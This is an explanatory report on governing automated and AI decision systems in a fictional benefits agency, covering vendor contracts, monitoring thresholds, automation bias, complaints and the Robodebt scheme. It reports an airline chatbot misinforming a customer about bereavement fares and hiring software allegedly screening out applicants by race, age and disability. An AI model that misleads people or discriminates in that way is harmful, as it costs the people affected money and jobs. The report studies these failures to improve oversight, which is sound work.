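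If one of a vendor's 20 customers reports a fault, the other 19 may keep using the system without knowing about it unless their contracts require the vendor to notify them of incidents. The contract should define incidents to include wrong decisions as well as security breaches, and set a deadline for notice in hours or days.

Daniel Weiss, the complaints owner, needs the vendor to tell him, before the claimant's appeal deadline, which factors produced a particular refusal. The lender in the SCHUFA case, for example, could not have explained the score it used. Legal rights to explanation and review are of little use to affected people if the deployer doesn't have this information to pass on.

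A contract that lets the agency suspend the system must also set what the agency pays during the suspension. Suppose the vendor charges $2 a decision, with a minimum of 20,000 decisions a month. If Grace Bello, who holds suspension authority, stops the system for a month, the agency still owes $40,000 and must pay for the fallback too. Vendors can fairly reply that they have reserved staff and servers. If the fee were waived only when the vendor turned out to be at fault, Bello would not know the cost when she had to decide. Allowing a fixed number of suspension days each year without a fee would help both sides plan.

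People may still contest old decisions after the contract ends. M-25-22 requires agencies to guard against depending on a single vendor, for example through contract terms on moving data and models. It also directs them to start arranging access and transfers as soon as they decide not to extend a contract. The invented agency should try this before launch by exporting some test records and opening them without the vendor's software.

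#### How common such terms are

The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) analysed AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah and found that 77% of the provisions were boilerplate, 5.3% addressed transparency and 2.4% addressed fairness and accountability. These shares do not show how many contracts lack such terms, because a contract with one excellent accountability clause among 40 provisions would score only 2.5%. But some of the contracts last a decade or more, so an omission can be hard to fix.

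A small city may have too little bargaining power to get all eight terms. It can join a *cooperative purchase*, in which one state negotiates a contract that other governments adopt. The Federation warns that sharing a contract also concentrates risk, because every government that joins inherits the same weak clauses.

### What vendors disclose when asked

The GovAI Coalition's fact sheet is meant to get information from vendors before a government buys from them. It contains 23 open questions about matters such as training data, performance and independent evaluations. More than 300 public bodies have used it, and the coalition keeps a public registry of completed sheets.

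Kuehnert and colleagues tested whether the answers were informative. Two researchers scored the 39 fact sheets that vendors had submitted by October 2025, using a three-point scale devised by the Center for Democracy & Technology, and settled disagreements by discussion. The team also interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public bodies.

Vendors did best at describing their product's purpose and limits, with 16 of the 39 sheets getting the top score. On training data, 22 got the lowest score and 10 the middle one. One vendor wrote that its data had been "collected with proprietary methods", and another mentioned "tens of thousands of images" without saying what they showed. Some of the reported performance figures were hard to interpret, such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". None of the evaluations used a public dataset that would have let a buyer compare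 products. Some vendors answered the performance question with business results, such as a 70 to 90 percent cut in report-writing time.

The scores measure what vendors wrote down, so a product with a poor fact sheet may still work well. The sample consists of vendors who wanted to sell to coalition members. The researchers volunteered with the coalition, but they advised governments not to base a rigorous technical evaluation on its fact sheet and advised the coalition not to certify products on the answers alone. They found the sheet more useful for starting a conversation, which agencies should follow with tests, pilots or independent audits.

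The Federation of American Scientists wants states to make vendor fact sheets a condition of winning or renewing a contract. That would stop vendors from declining to fill one in, but the interviews suggest that their answers would still lack detail, because vendors worry about who will read them. An agency could ask for a short public sheet and a confidential annex, and make the annex part of the contract. A vendor that promised 90% accuracy on the agency's own test cases would then be in breach if it delivered 80%.

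### Vendors' reasons for holding back

Vendors told Kuehnert and colleagues that anything they gave a government might reach a competitor through a public-records request. One said of the company's methods, "that's our edge". This is a serious concern for a small firm whose product is largely well-written instructions to another company's model. But most of what the agency needs is less sensitive. Nair can measure an error rate by sending in test cases, without seeing any code, and can compare version numbers without knowing what changed inside the model. An auditor can inspect the vendor's more sensitive records under a confidentiality agreement.

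A vendor's help with complaints is harder to reconcile with secrecy, because a true explanation of a refusal reveals something about how the system works. Trade secrecy may justify withholding the formula from competitors, but a claimant must be told the reason for a refusal before she can contest it. If the vendor will not allow even that disclosure, the agency should not use the product to decide who gets a benefit.

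Another argument is that vendors cannot control how customers use their products. One fact sheet stated that outcomes "totally depend on the use case", and FAST Enterprises said much the same about Michigan's logic trees. This is partly true, because a good model gives bad results if the agency feeds it old wage records or sets the cut-off too strictly. But the vendor still chooses the default settings, writes the instructions and decides what warnings users see.

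The vendor can sensibly be made responsible for performance under stated conditions, and the agency for keeping to those conditions. The AI Act works roughly this way, since the deployer must follow the provider's instructions. This division fails if the conditions are unrealistic. A vendor could advertise a system that clears 1,000 renewals a day, then write in the instructions that an official must independently check every result. The agency would break that condition the first time it was busy, and the vendor could use the breach to excuse every later fault. Adler should therefore have her staff test the instructions at full workload before she signs.

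Vendors that build on another company's model also rely on that company to tell them about changes, so they cannot reliably promise 30 days' notice if the company can replace the model overnight. The agency can ask to see the relevant part of the vendor's contract with that company, or require the vendor to use a fixed model version for an agreed period.

### When the dispute reaches a court

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the deployer denied responsibility for its chatbot's answer to a customer. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died in 2022, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that customers could claim the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket. The answer linked to another page on the site, where the airline stated that it did not give the reduction after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and later applied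 for the refund, which Air Canada refused.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told Moffatt. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It also found that a customer had no reason to know that one page was more reliable than another. The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

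The case has attracted more attention than its legal weight warrants. The tribunal handles small claims, its decisions do not bind other courts, and the chatbot gave Moffatt information but decided nothing about him. No vendor was a party, so the tribunal did not have to divide responsibility between two companies. But the principle applies at least as strongly to a benefits agency, because claimants cannot switch to another provider.

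*Mobley v. Workday* is a case against a vendor, Workday, which sells software that employers use to screen job applicants. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued the company in 2023 (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). Mobley says its screening blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers had considered him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*, 2026). One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied.

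US discrimination law mainly binds employers, and Workday was not Mobley's prospective employer. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin nevertheless let the main claims proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' *agent*. The complaint alleged that employers had delegated a traditional part of hiring to Workday's software by letting it reject some applicants and advance others. Lin contrasted this with an employer using a spreadsheet to sort applicants, which delegates no judgement to the spreadsheet's maker. On this reasoning, a vendor's legal exposure grows as its product takes over more of the decision.

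Workday later argued that California's discrimination law did not apply when it screened people outside California for jobs that were also outside the state. At a hearing in June 2026, Judge Lin called this argument "odd" because it seemed to expose the company to the laws of all 50 states and of other countries (Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*). She rejected it on 22 June, holding that Workday could be liable under California law because it had allegedly taken part in the discrimination from its headquarters there (Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026).

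Lin also refused to dismiss a claim that the software can screen out disabled people through indirect signs, such as employment gaps. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the procedure for adding it.

Workday calls the allegations false. It says that its tools do not make hiring decisions, use only qualifications to assess applicants and are rigorously tested for harm to protected groups. The June ruling allowed most of the challenged claims to proceed without deciding whether Workday's account is true. To decide that, the court will need evidence of what the software recommended and what employers then did. If most employers never looked at the applicants the software ranked lowest, Workday will find it hard to defend its statement that the tools make no hiring decisions.

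Workday's potential liability does not release the employers, who may have broken the same laws by relying on its recommendations. A contract can include an *indemnity*, a promise by one company to cover the other's legal costs and damages, but it cannot take away an applicant's right to sue either of them. An indemnity also protects a company only to the extent that the other can pay, and one of the vendors that Kuehnert and colleagues interviewed had a staff of one.

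## Monitoring: who watches the live system and what they must report

Priya Nair, the monitoring owner at the invented benefits agency, can read the system's logs and get advance notice of updates if the contract provides for both. She can't learn from either how many people the agency wrongly refuses, so her analysts have to recheck decisions. She also has to know beforehand which results she must report and to whom.

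*De-Risking Automated Decisions* (Caetano, Davis and colleagues, 2022) defines monitoring as the means by which managers learn what their subordinates are doing, so that they can control it. Managers used to learn some of this informally, because an auditor could ask a caseworker why she had refused a claim. The paper describes the *monitoring gaps* that can open when software takes over such work. Nobody may be able to read the rules the software follows, and it may keep no record of why it reached a decision.

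### What the monitoring owner measures

Nair tracks five things. The limits below are invented, and a real agency would have to derive its own from its test results.

| Measure | How Nair gets it | Result she must report |
|---|---|---|
| Audited error rate | Analysts recheck 400 random decisions a week | 17 or more wrongful refusals |
| Differences between groups | Analysts recheck 100 extra files from one group at a time | 7 or more wrongful refusals |
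| Changes in incoming cases | Weekly counts by type of income, language and region | Any group's share doubles |
| Vendor updates | The vendor's notices and the version number in the logs | Any version that the approver has not accepted |
| Overruling by staff | The logs, plus a recheck of 25 overruled cases | The rate halves or doubles, or most of the 25 were wrong to overrule |

Only the audits measure harm directly. The other figures can warn Nair earlier or help her find the cause.

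Changes in incoming cases can make even an unmodified system worse. *Operation and Monitoring of an AI System*, a training text on EU data protection, gives the example of a university that starts teaching courses in Chinese. Software that predicts students' results without considering their language skills may then misjudge them. The text adds that an error rate may be acceptable for a thousand cases a day but not for a million. If the invented agency extended its system from 1,000 to 5,000 decisions a day and 2% were still wrongful refusals, their number would rise from 20 to 100 a day. Nair should therefore report the number of people affected as well as the percentage.

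An audit also needs a correct answer to compare the decision with. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) found in the NIST report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* that such answers are often late, expensive or unavailable. Benefits decisions are among the easier ones to audit, because an analyst can usually work out from the documents whether someone qualifies. Hiring is harder, because an employer never finds out how well a rejected applicant would have done the job. In either case, analysts should reach their own conclusion before they see the system's, since people who see an answer first tend to agree with it.

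### Setting the alarm

Even if the system doesn't change, the number of errors in the audit will vary from week to week. The *standard error* measures how far a sample's error rate typically differs from the true rate by chance. For 400 decisions and a true rate of 2%, it is √(0.02 × 0.98 ÷ 400), or 0.7 percentage points. Nair sets her alarm three standard errors above 2%, which is 4.1%. Since 4.1% of 400 is 16.4, the alarm goes off at 17 errors.

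At a true error rate of 2%, an audit would find 17 or more errors by chance only about once in six years. After the vendor's update raises the rate to 5%, the analysts should find about 20 errors a week. Each audit then has about a 79% chance of triggering the alarm, and the chance that two in a row miss the change is under 5%. The faulty version would cause 300 extra wrongful refusals in two weeks, compared with 1,950 if nobody notices for 13 weeks.

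Smaller samples are much less reliable. The table assumes 15 minutes per file.

| Files per week | Analysts' hours | Standard error | Alarm | Chance that one audit detects the rise to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 1.4 points | 7 errors | 23% |
| 300 | 75 | 0.8 points | 14 errors | 64% |
| 400 | 100 | 0.7 points | 17 errors | 79% |
| 1,000 | 250 | 0.4 points | 34 errors | 99% |

Nair's two analysts can check about 300 files a week if they do nothing else, so she needs a third before she can promise 400. She could also lower the alarm threshold to two standard errors, or 14 errors. That would raise the chance of detection to about 94%, but cause a false alarm about every seven months. If each alarm stops the system and delays thousands of renewals, her colleagues may soon start ignoring the alarms.

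The agency could save time by sampling only refusals. Suppose it normally refuses 500 of its 5,000 weekly renewals, 100 (20%) of them wrongly. After the update, it refuses 650, 250 (38%) of them wrongly. An audit of 100 refusals would take 25 hours and, with the alarm again set at three standard errors, would detect the change about nine times in ten. But it would miss people whom the system wrongly approves, so the agency still needs some random checks of all decisions.

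#### Errors that affect a small group

Suppose seasonal workers make up 5% of claimants, or 250 a week, and the update harms only them, raising their rate of wrongful refusals from 2% to 20%. The system would wrongly refuse 45 more people a week, but the overall rate would rise only to 2.9%. The 400-file audit would then have about an 8% chance of triggering its alarm. It would include around 20 seasonal workers, too few to estimate their rate reliably.

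A separate sample of 100 seasonal workers' files would contain about 20 errors and almost certainly reach its limit of seven. But if their error rate rose to just 5%, the sample would reach that limit only 23% of the time. Nair could combine several weeks' results, but the warning would come later. Checking ten groups every week would take 250 hours of work a week and produce about two false alarms a year. She therefore has to choose which groups to watch, and the approval tests and caseworkers' knowledge of the rules are better guides than the categories that happen to be in the database.

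#### Why the limits must come before the launch

If the agency doesn't define a bad result until one occurs, people who want to keep the system can argue about the standard. Ruth Adler, who approved the launch, might say of 18 errors that two were borderline and the week was unusual, and she might be right. But if she agreed to the limit of 17 before launch, Nair has to send the report anyway, and Adler can attach her explanation.

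Nair must also compare each month's rate with a fixed starting rate. If Nair compares it only with the previous month's, a rise of 0.2 points a month will take it from 2% to 5% in 15 months without any single increase looking alarming.

Each alarm goes on the same day to Adler and to Grace Bello, who can suspend the system. A missed audit should also count as an alarm. Otherwise, they would receive no alarms whether the system was working or an analyst had skipped three weeks of audits. Caetano and colleagues describe how companies usually divide such checks. The business manages its own risks, a separate compliance team checks that it follows the rules, and internal auditors report to the board. A benefits agency could similarly have its internal auditors redo some of Nair's files.

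Agencies have no established standard to copy. Rao and colleagues drew on three workshops with more than 250 participants and a review of 87 papers. Participants asked for performance baselines and "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review or correction. They also said it was often unclear who should monitor, who could act on the results and what should happen after someone detected an anomaly. Many agencies were already using these systems when the workshops took place in 2025.

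### A human who checks every output

Organisations often rely on a person to review each output before it takes effect. A reviewer who sees one file at a time cannot measure an error rate, and automation bias often keeps people from noticing a computer's mistakes. This review is therefore not necessarily more thorough than an audit, even though it covers every case.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 online workers to check figures that an AI had supposedly copied from companies' tables of greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had planted errors in the figures. Participants caught 82% of spelling errors, such as confused digits, but only 31% of errors that they could not recognise without applying the rules they had been given. A benefits system that misreads seasonal wages makes the second kind of error.

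Some participants, chosen at random, had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected one, and they rejected fewer figures than the others. A caseworker who can confirm a refusal with one click but has to write a paragraph to reverse it also has to do extra work to disagree with the system. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants had no clear effect, perhaps because it was only 75 pence. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures.

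Professionals have also done poorly at supervising AI. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring and lending decisions with AI advice. Some received advice from a system designed to be fair and others from one that discriminated, and both groups were equally likely to follow it. The fair system reduced gender bias, according to the EU Policy Lab (2025), so the choice of system did more to prevent discrimination than the people supervising it.

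*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. The AI was simulated and its error rate was high, so these figures don't show how often a hospital's radiologists would be misled.

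The EU's AI Act mentions automation bias by name, as Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) discuss in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*. Training is a natural remedy, but knowing about the bias may not be enough to prevent it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial with doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. According to NEJM Clinician, all 44 had completed a 20-hour course on AI and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT on six fictional cases. Doctors whose version of ChatGPT's advice contained planted errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

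Not every study finds automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies with evidence of it and four without. Five of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the task, while all four of the others used experts on tasks from their own field. When studies of experts doing realistic work did find an effect, it was much weaker. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, found no detectable difference between the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help and those who did not. That result is reassuring about doctors copying the AI, but it does not show what they would do when the AI was wrong. The radiologists and the hiring professionals were also experts, so an agency can't assume that experience will protect its own staff.

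#### Green's argument against relying on reviewers

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 such policies. Green argues that most evidence shows people cannot do what these policies ask. Agencies often adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to pick out its bad predictions, which is harder than making a prediction.

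His other objection is that such policies do damage even when everyone follows them. They reassure legislators and the public that a faulty system is safe to use, and they turn front-line workers into moral crumple zones. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", though he had himself said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective should have investigated properly, but the chief and the vendors were responsible for giving the detective such a tool.

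Green also shows why Nair should interpret the overruling rate carefully. Frequent overruling can be harmful, even though some official guidance treats constant agreement with a system as a sign that reviewers are rubber-stamping its output. American judges often overruled recommendations to release defendants before trial, and they were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. A rate of 3% could mean that caseworkers are correcting 30 wrongful refusals a day or wrongly refusing 30 people whom the system had approved, so Nair's analysts recheck some of the overruled cases.

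Much of Green's evidence concerns predictions that a reviewer cannot verify, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. A caseworker can check a benefit decision against payslips and a tenancy agreement, so review should work better there. Green also cites a study of child welfare staff who overruled many of an algorithm's errors, and he does not want governments simply to remove reviewers. Most of the 41 policies take it for granted that human review works. Green wants agencies, before they adopt a system, to publish evidence that the proposed kind of review works and to get approval after public scrutiny.

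#### When human review helps

Reviewers need enough time and a practical way to check the answer. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier research in which explanations of an AI's output reduced over-reliance when checking the output was easier than doing the task alone. In other cases, explanations could increase over-reliance. A caseworker told that a claim failed because "income in March exceeded the limit" can check one payslip. A list of 40 weighted factors may make the refusal look scientific without helping the caseworker check it.

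The agency can give caseworkers more time per file by having them review fewer cases. Its ten caseworkers have four and a half minutes per file when they sign all 1,000 daily decisions. If they reviewed only the 100 daily refusals, each would have ten files a day and 45 minutes per file. However, nobody would review the approvals, apart from those in Nair's audit, and some people who do not qualify would be approved.

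Another method is to have reviewers decide before they see the system's recommendation. Both Green and *Trusting the Tool* report that this can reduce over-reliance. Doing it for every renewal would use most of the time the system was meant to save, so it suits difficult cases and audits.

Specific warnings also help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT, and planted serious errors in the advice for three of them. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other AI models. They scored significantly higher than the doctors who saw only the advice. A live system should be wrong far less than half the time, so its reviewers would see mostly green lights and may stop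 checking. If the rating models share the system's blind spots, the light will also be green for the errors reviewers most need to catch.

The choice of reviewer also matters. According to *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), reviewers are usually either subject experts, who can judge whether an output is correct, or people trained to detect AI failures. Both need the authority to change the result and a manager who doesn't count every reversal against their daily target.

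Nair can test whether the agency's own reviewers meet these conditions by putting fictional claims with known errors into their queue, before launch and periodically afterwards, and counting how many errors they catch. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes a more exact measure of automation bias, which is how often people who were right at first switch to the system's wrong answer. If caseworkers catch only three of ten planted errors, Adler should not rely on their review to catch most mistakes.

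### What record-keeping leaves out

Audits, alarms and reviews all depend on records, and people change their work when they know someone is recording it. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) uses its title as a term for the way organisations rearrange their work to produce the records that accountability requires, along with the side effects. The idea comes from the computer scientist Philip Agre, who observed in 1993 that computers can track an activity only after someone has divided it into units they can record. Anything that does not fit those units may go unseen.

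Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 people in 21 countries who worked with or managed algorithmic systems. Of these, 58 said record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of them thought the changes were positive. For example, some employees had become more careful. But 23 respondents reported that employees had resisted or evaded the record-keeping. One described colleagues who altered large amounts of information to match their performance targets, then changed it back after the audit. In 47 cases, the organisation also used the records to monitor or improve staff performance.

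The respondents came from an online recruitment platform, mostly had no more than five years' experience and described their own workplaces, so the survey cannot show how common such behaviour is in benefits agencies. It does show how Nair's figures could mislead. If managers expect caseworkers to overrule 3% of decisions, caseworkers can reach that rate by reversing a few easy cases and letting the difficult ones through unread, and the log will still look normal.

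Nair can make this less likely by keeping the overruling figures out of staff appraisals, having her analysts choose the audit files at random, and storing the logs where caseworkers and their managers can't edit them. Problems missing from the records are harder to notice. Participants in the NIST workshops worried about the *streetlight effect*, the habit of searching where data are easy to find. A claimant who gives up halfway through a confusing online form never receives a decision, so no audit of decisions will include her. Nair would have to count abandoned forms, phone some of the people who started them, and ask caseworkers what they are hearing. The complaints owner's weekly figures will also help, but they cover only people who managed to complain.

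## Complaints: correcting one case and detecting a pattern

Daniel Weiss, the complaints owner at the invented benefits agency, must get wrong decisions corrected and tell his colleagues when many decisions are going wrong for the same reason. An agency can correct every case that reaches it and still leave a faulty system running, because each correction fixes only one case and nobody may be checking whether the cases share a cause.

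### From the refusal letter to a corrected decision

A claimant can contest a refusal only if she understands it. The agency should tell her in its letter that it used AI, why it refused her claim, whom to contact and by what date. The reason matters most, and it should be specific enough for her to check. A seasonal worker can't check "Your income is above the limit", but if the agency writes "We counted wages of $1,900 a month from January to June", she can reply that she earned that amount only in January and February.

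Weiss should accept complaints by phone, post, web form and in person, and his staff should also log problems that caseworkers and advice charities report. Any Michigan claimants who gave up when the collections unit told them to call another number would have been missing from a count of complaints. The agency should finish its review before it collects money from a claimant, because a refund months later will not recover a flat she has already lost.

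Reviewers need the claimant's documents, enough time to read them and the authority to change the result. They also have to apply the law itself, whereas Michigan's staff followed the software's logic trees.

When reviewers uphold a complaint, they should record the cause and the model version, then search the logs for other people with the same problem. In the 13 weeks after the vendor's update, the system wrongly refuses 3,250 people. If 4% of them complain and the agency corrects only those cases, it helps 130 people and leaves 3,120 without their benefit. The agency should reopen the other cases without waiting for those people to complain.

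Every week, Weiss sends his figures to Priya Nair, who monitors the system, and to Grace Bello, who can suspend it. They need the number of complaints, the number upheld, the causes and the number still waiting for a decision.

### Why few complaints do not mean few errors

Suppose that 4% of the people the agency refuses file a complaint, whether or not the refusal was right, and that Weiss's staff judge every complaint correctly.

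| Per week | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 500 | 650 |
| Wrongful refusals | 100 | 250 |
| Complaints from people wrongly refused | 4 | 10 |
| Complaints from people rightly refused | 16 | 16 |
| All complaints | 20 | 26 |
| Share of complaints upheld | 20% | 38% |

The update causes 150 more people to lose their benefit each week, but the agency receives only six more complaints. Without any fault, the agency would still receive 26 or more complaints in about one week in nine, so a manager who watched only the total could reasonably ignore the rise.

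The 4% is an assumption, and the real figure depends on how hard it is to complain. Some people don't realise that the decision was wrong, and others are ill, miss the deadline or doubt that anyone will listen. If the agency moved its complaint form to an obscure page after the update and the rate fell to 2%, it would receive 13 complaints a week, fewer than the 20 a week it received when the system worked better.

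The share upheld would still be 38%, because the obscure page deters rightly and wrongly refused people alike, so the share is a better warning than the total number of complaints. People who know they qualify may be more likely to complain, which makes the share an inexact measure of errors, but a sharp rise would be hard to explain by that alone. One week's complaints are too few to rely on, but over four weeks Weiss should see about 40 of 104 complaints upheld, compared with about 21 at the old rate. He could agree before launch to raise an alarm whenever the share passes 30% over four weeks.

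Staff can also distort this figure unintentionally by recording a corrected refusal as "new information received" instead of "upheld". The share then stays low while the errors continue.

Nair's weekly audit of 400 files will usually detect the update before the complaints do. Complaints can still reveal a cause that nobody thought to look for. Her audit includes only about 20 seasonal workers, but Weiss would know to check that group if three complaints about seasonal wages were upheld in one week.

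### Robodebt: the warnings that did not stop the scheme

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran for more than four years while the government corrected errors in some individual cases but kept the method that had caused them. The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits, compared the income people had reported with annual figures from the tax office. When the two differed, it asked the person to explain the difference, sometimes for wages from as far back as 2010–11. If the person did not reply or could not document each fortnight's pay, the department could spread the annual figure evenly over the fortnights and demand repayment.

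The law based benefits on actual income in each fortnight, so averaging could make honest reports look false, as it did in Michigan. Staff had used averaging before, but rarely, and usually with the recipient's agreement.

The scheme began in July 2015 and moved online a year later. It initially targeted 866,857 possible overpayments, according to extracts from the official inquiry's report posted online by Self-Employed Australia, an advocacy group. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that the scheme wrongly accused hundreds of thousands of people of owing money.

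#### Who knew

The inquiry, a Royal Commission, heard 115 witnesses (The New Daily, 2023) and reported in July 2023. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet has released a summary of the commission's findings, which describes these and other warnings.

| Date | Warning | What officials did |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits law, advised that averaging might not be lawful. Human Services found that just over 95% of averaged debts differed from those calculated by hand. | The proposal that went to Cabinet in March 2015 did not mention averaging. |
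| May–June 2015 | In a pilot with 2,600 people, about 60% did not respond to the department. | Officials dropped a written briefing for the head of Human Services. |
| 2016 to January 2017 | Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, warned that staff lacked the information to investigate debts properly. She eventually emailed the head of the department. | The head failed to engage with her concerns. |
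| Early 2017 | The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, asked for legal advice on averaging. | Social Services withheld the 2014 advice, then sent it with a false explanation. |
| By June 2017 | Consultants at PricewaterhouseCoopers had almost finished a critical report. | The head of Human Services decided that they should not deliver it. |
| August 2018 | A law firm sent Social Services draft advice on whether averaging was lawful. | The department paid the bill but never had the advice finalised. |
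| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, gave an opinion on averaging. | The minister learned of it five weeks later. |

The Commission concluded that Kathryn Campbell, who headed Human Services until September 2017, knew that the 2015 proposal would mislead Cabinet but stayed silent. Campbell called her failure to correct it an oversight. The Commission also found that Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, had read that the plan needed a change in the law. It said he did not ask why the later version contradicted this, and so allowed Cabinet to be misled. Morrison maintains that he relied on his department's advice and that the advice was wrong, AAP News reported in March 2026. The national anti-corruption commission had by then finished its own investigation and made no recommendations.

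By early 2017 there were so many complaints that they strained the department's system for handling them, and ministers could not have missed them. According to the summary, Alan Tudge, the human services minister, made the online system easier to use and required a manual step before staff applied an average, but he left averaging in place. The government also used the media to attack its critics and singled out recipients who had complained. The Commission called Tudge's use of recipients' information an abuse of power. Such treatment can discourage others from complaining, so a later fall in complaints would have been poor evidence that the scheme had improved.

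In the public debate, critics cited a 20% error rate because the department had said that about 80% of its initial letters led to a debt. That rate missed any false debt produced by averaging, which would have counted among the 80%. Only a recalculation from actual payslips could have shown how many debts were wrong.

#### The tribunal rulings

People could challenge their debts at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions. On 8 March 2017 one of its members, the law professor Terry Carney, ruled that averaged tax data could not prove a debt. He directed Human Services to recalculate the debt in that case from fortnightly salary records, which it had the legal power to obtain. In the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, a minister described to Parliament five such rulings by Carney, of which this was the first. The minister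 added that the Royal Commission had counted at least 424 cases in which the tribunal had ruled on averaging.

A department lawyer found no grounds to appeal against the March ruling, and the department did not appeal. It followed such rulings only as far as was convenient in each case and kept averaging other people's income. More than half of the debts it calculated between mid-2017 and the end of the scheme still involved averaging.

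Human Services argued that not all other tribunal members had adopted Carney's reasoning. A department need not abandon a national programme after losing one case, but Human Services could have appealed or asked for independent advice, and it did neither. The tribunal did not publish its first-tier rulings, and according to The Canberra Times, an appeal to the second tier would have made the cases public. In its own analysis of a May 2018 ruling, the department noted that an appeal would expose the question of legality and undermine the scheme's "whole approach".

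The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that Elizabeth Bundy, who ran internal reviews and appeals at Human Services, admitted she had never read Carney's first ruling. She did send summaries of the tribunal's cases to the department's chief lawyer, Annette Musolino, in April and May 2017. Musolino accepted that she had failed to set up a system for monitoring the legal issues in such rulings. The department had one official for appeals and another for legal advice, but neither made sure that a series of defeats led to a decision about the scheme.

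The government stopped using averaging as the sole basis for a debt on 19 November 2019, two years and eight months after Carney's first ruling. By then two recipients, Madeleine Masterton and Deanna Amato, had taken the government to the Federal Court. The department recalculated Masterton's debt within days of her application, and the Commission found that the government had tried to avoid a judgment on averaging in both cases. The court declared Amato's debt unlawful later in November.

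#### What it cost and what changed

The government had budgeted for the scheme to save A$4.77 billion, but the Commission estimated that it saved A$406 million and cost A$971 million, a net loss of A$565 million. In 2020 the government agreed to a settlement of A$1.2 billion, most of it in refunds and cancelled debts. In June 2026 a judge approved a further A$548.5 million, including A$475 million for about 125,000 people, an average of A$3,800 each. SBS News puts the government's total cost at more than A$2.4 billion. The payments are due by the end of 2026 and exempt from tax, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026) records that Parliament passed the necessary law in September.

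The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, including that both departments tell senior officials about significant tribunal rulings and that the tribunal publish them. It also recommended better ways for front-line staff to report problems, and a pause in debt recovery during disputes unless a law expressly allowed it to continue. For automated decisions in general, it said the government should consider a consistent legal framework with a clear path to review, and a body with the power to audit such systems.

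Some of this has happened. Social Services says its head now receives monthly reports on litigation. A new Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the old tribunal in October 2024, and its founding law requires it to publish rulings with significant legal or policy implications. The government later paused benefit cancellations under another automated system. But in March 2026, the member of parliament Kate Chaney (2026) was still calling for a law on automated decisions.

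Better reporting might not have been enough, because the Commission found that some officials concealed what they knew. If Weiss reports his count only to Ruth Adler, who approved the launch, she can ignore it. Sending the count to Bello as well and publishing it every quarter would make it harder to ignore.

### Rights to an explanation, a review and a complaint

European law gives affected people several rights but mostly leaves them to take the first step. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises it. Where the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, state her view and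 contest the result. A benefits agency will usually rely on a law, which must then contain suitable safeguards of its own.

The GDPR also entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of such a decision. In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman a contract of about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the credit company had used her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's. SCHUFA, the German credit agency that withheld its factors from OQ, could therefore no longer do so simply by citing trade secrets.

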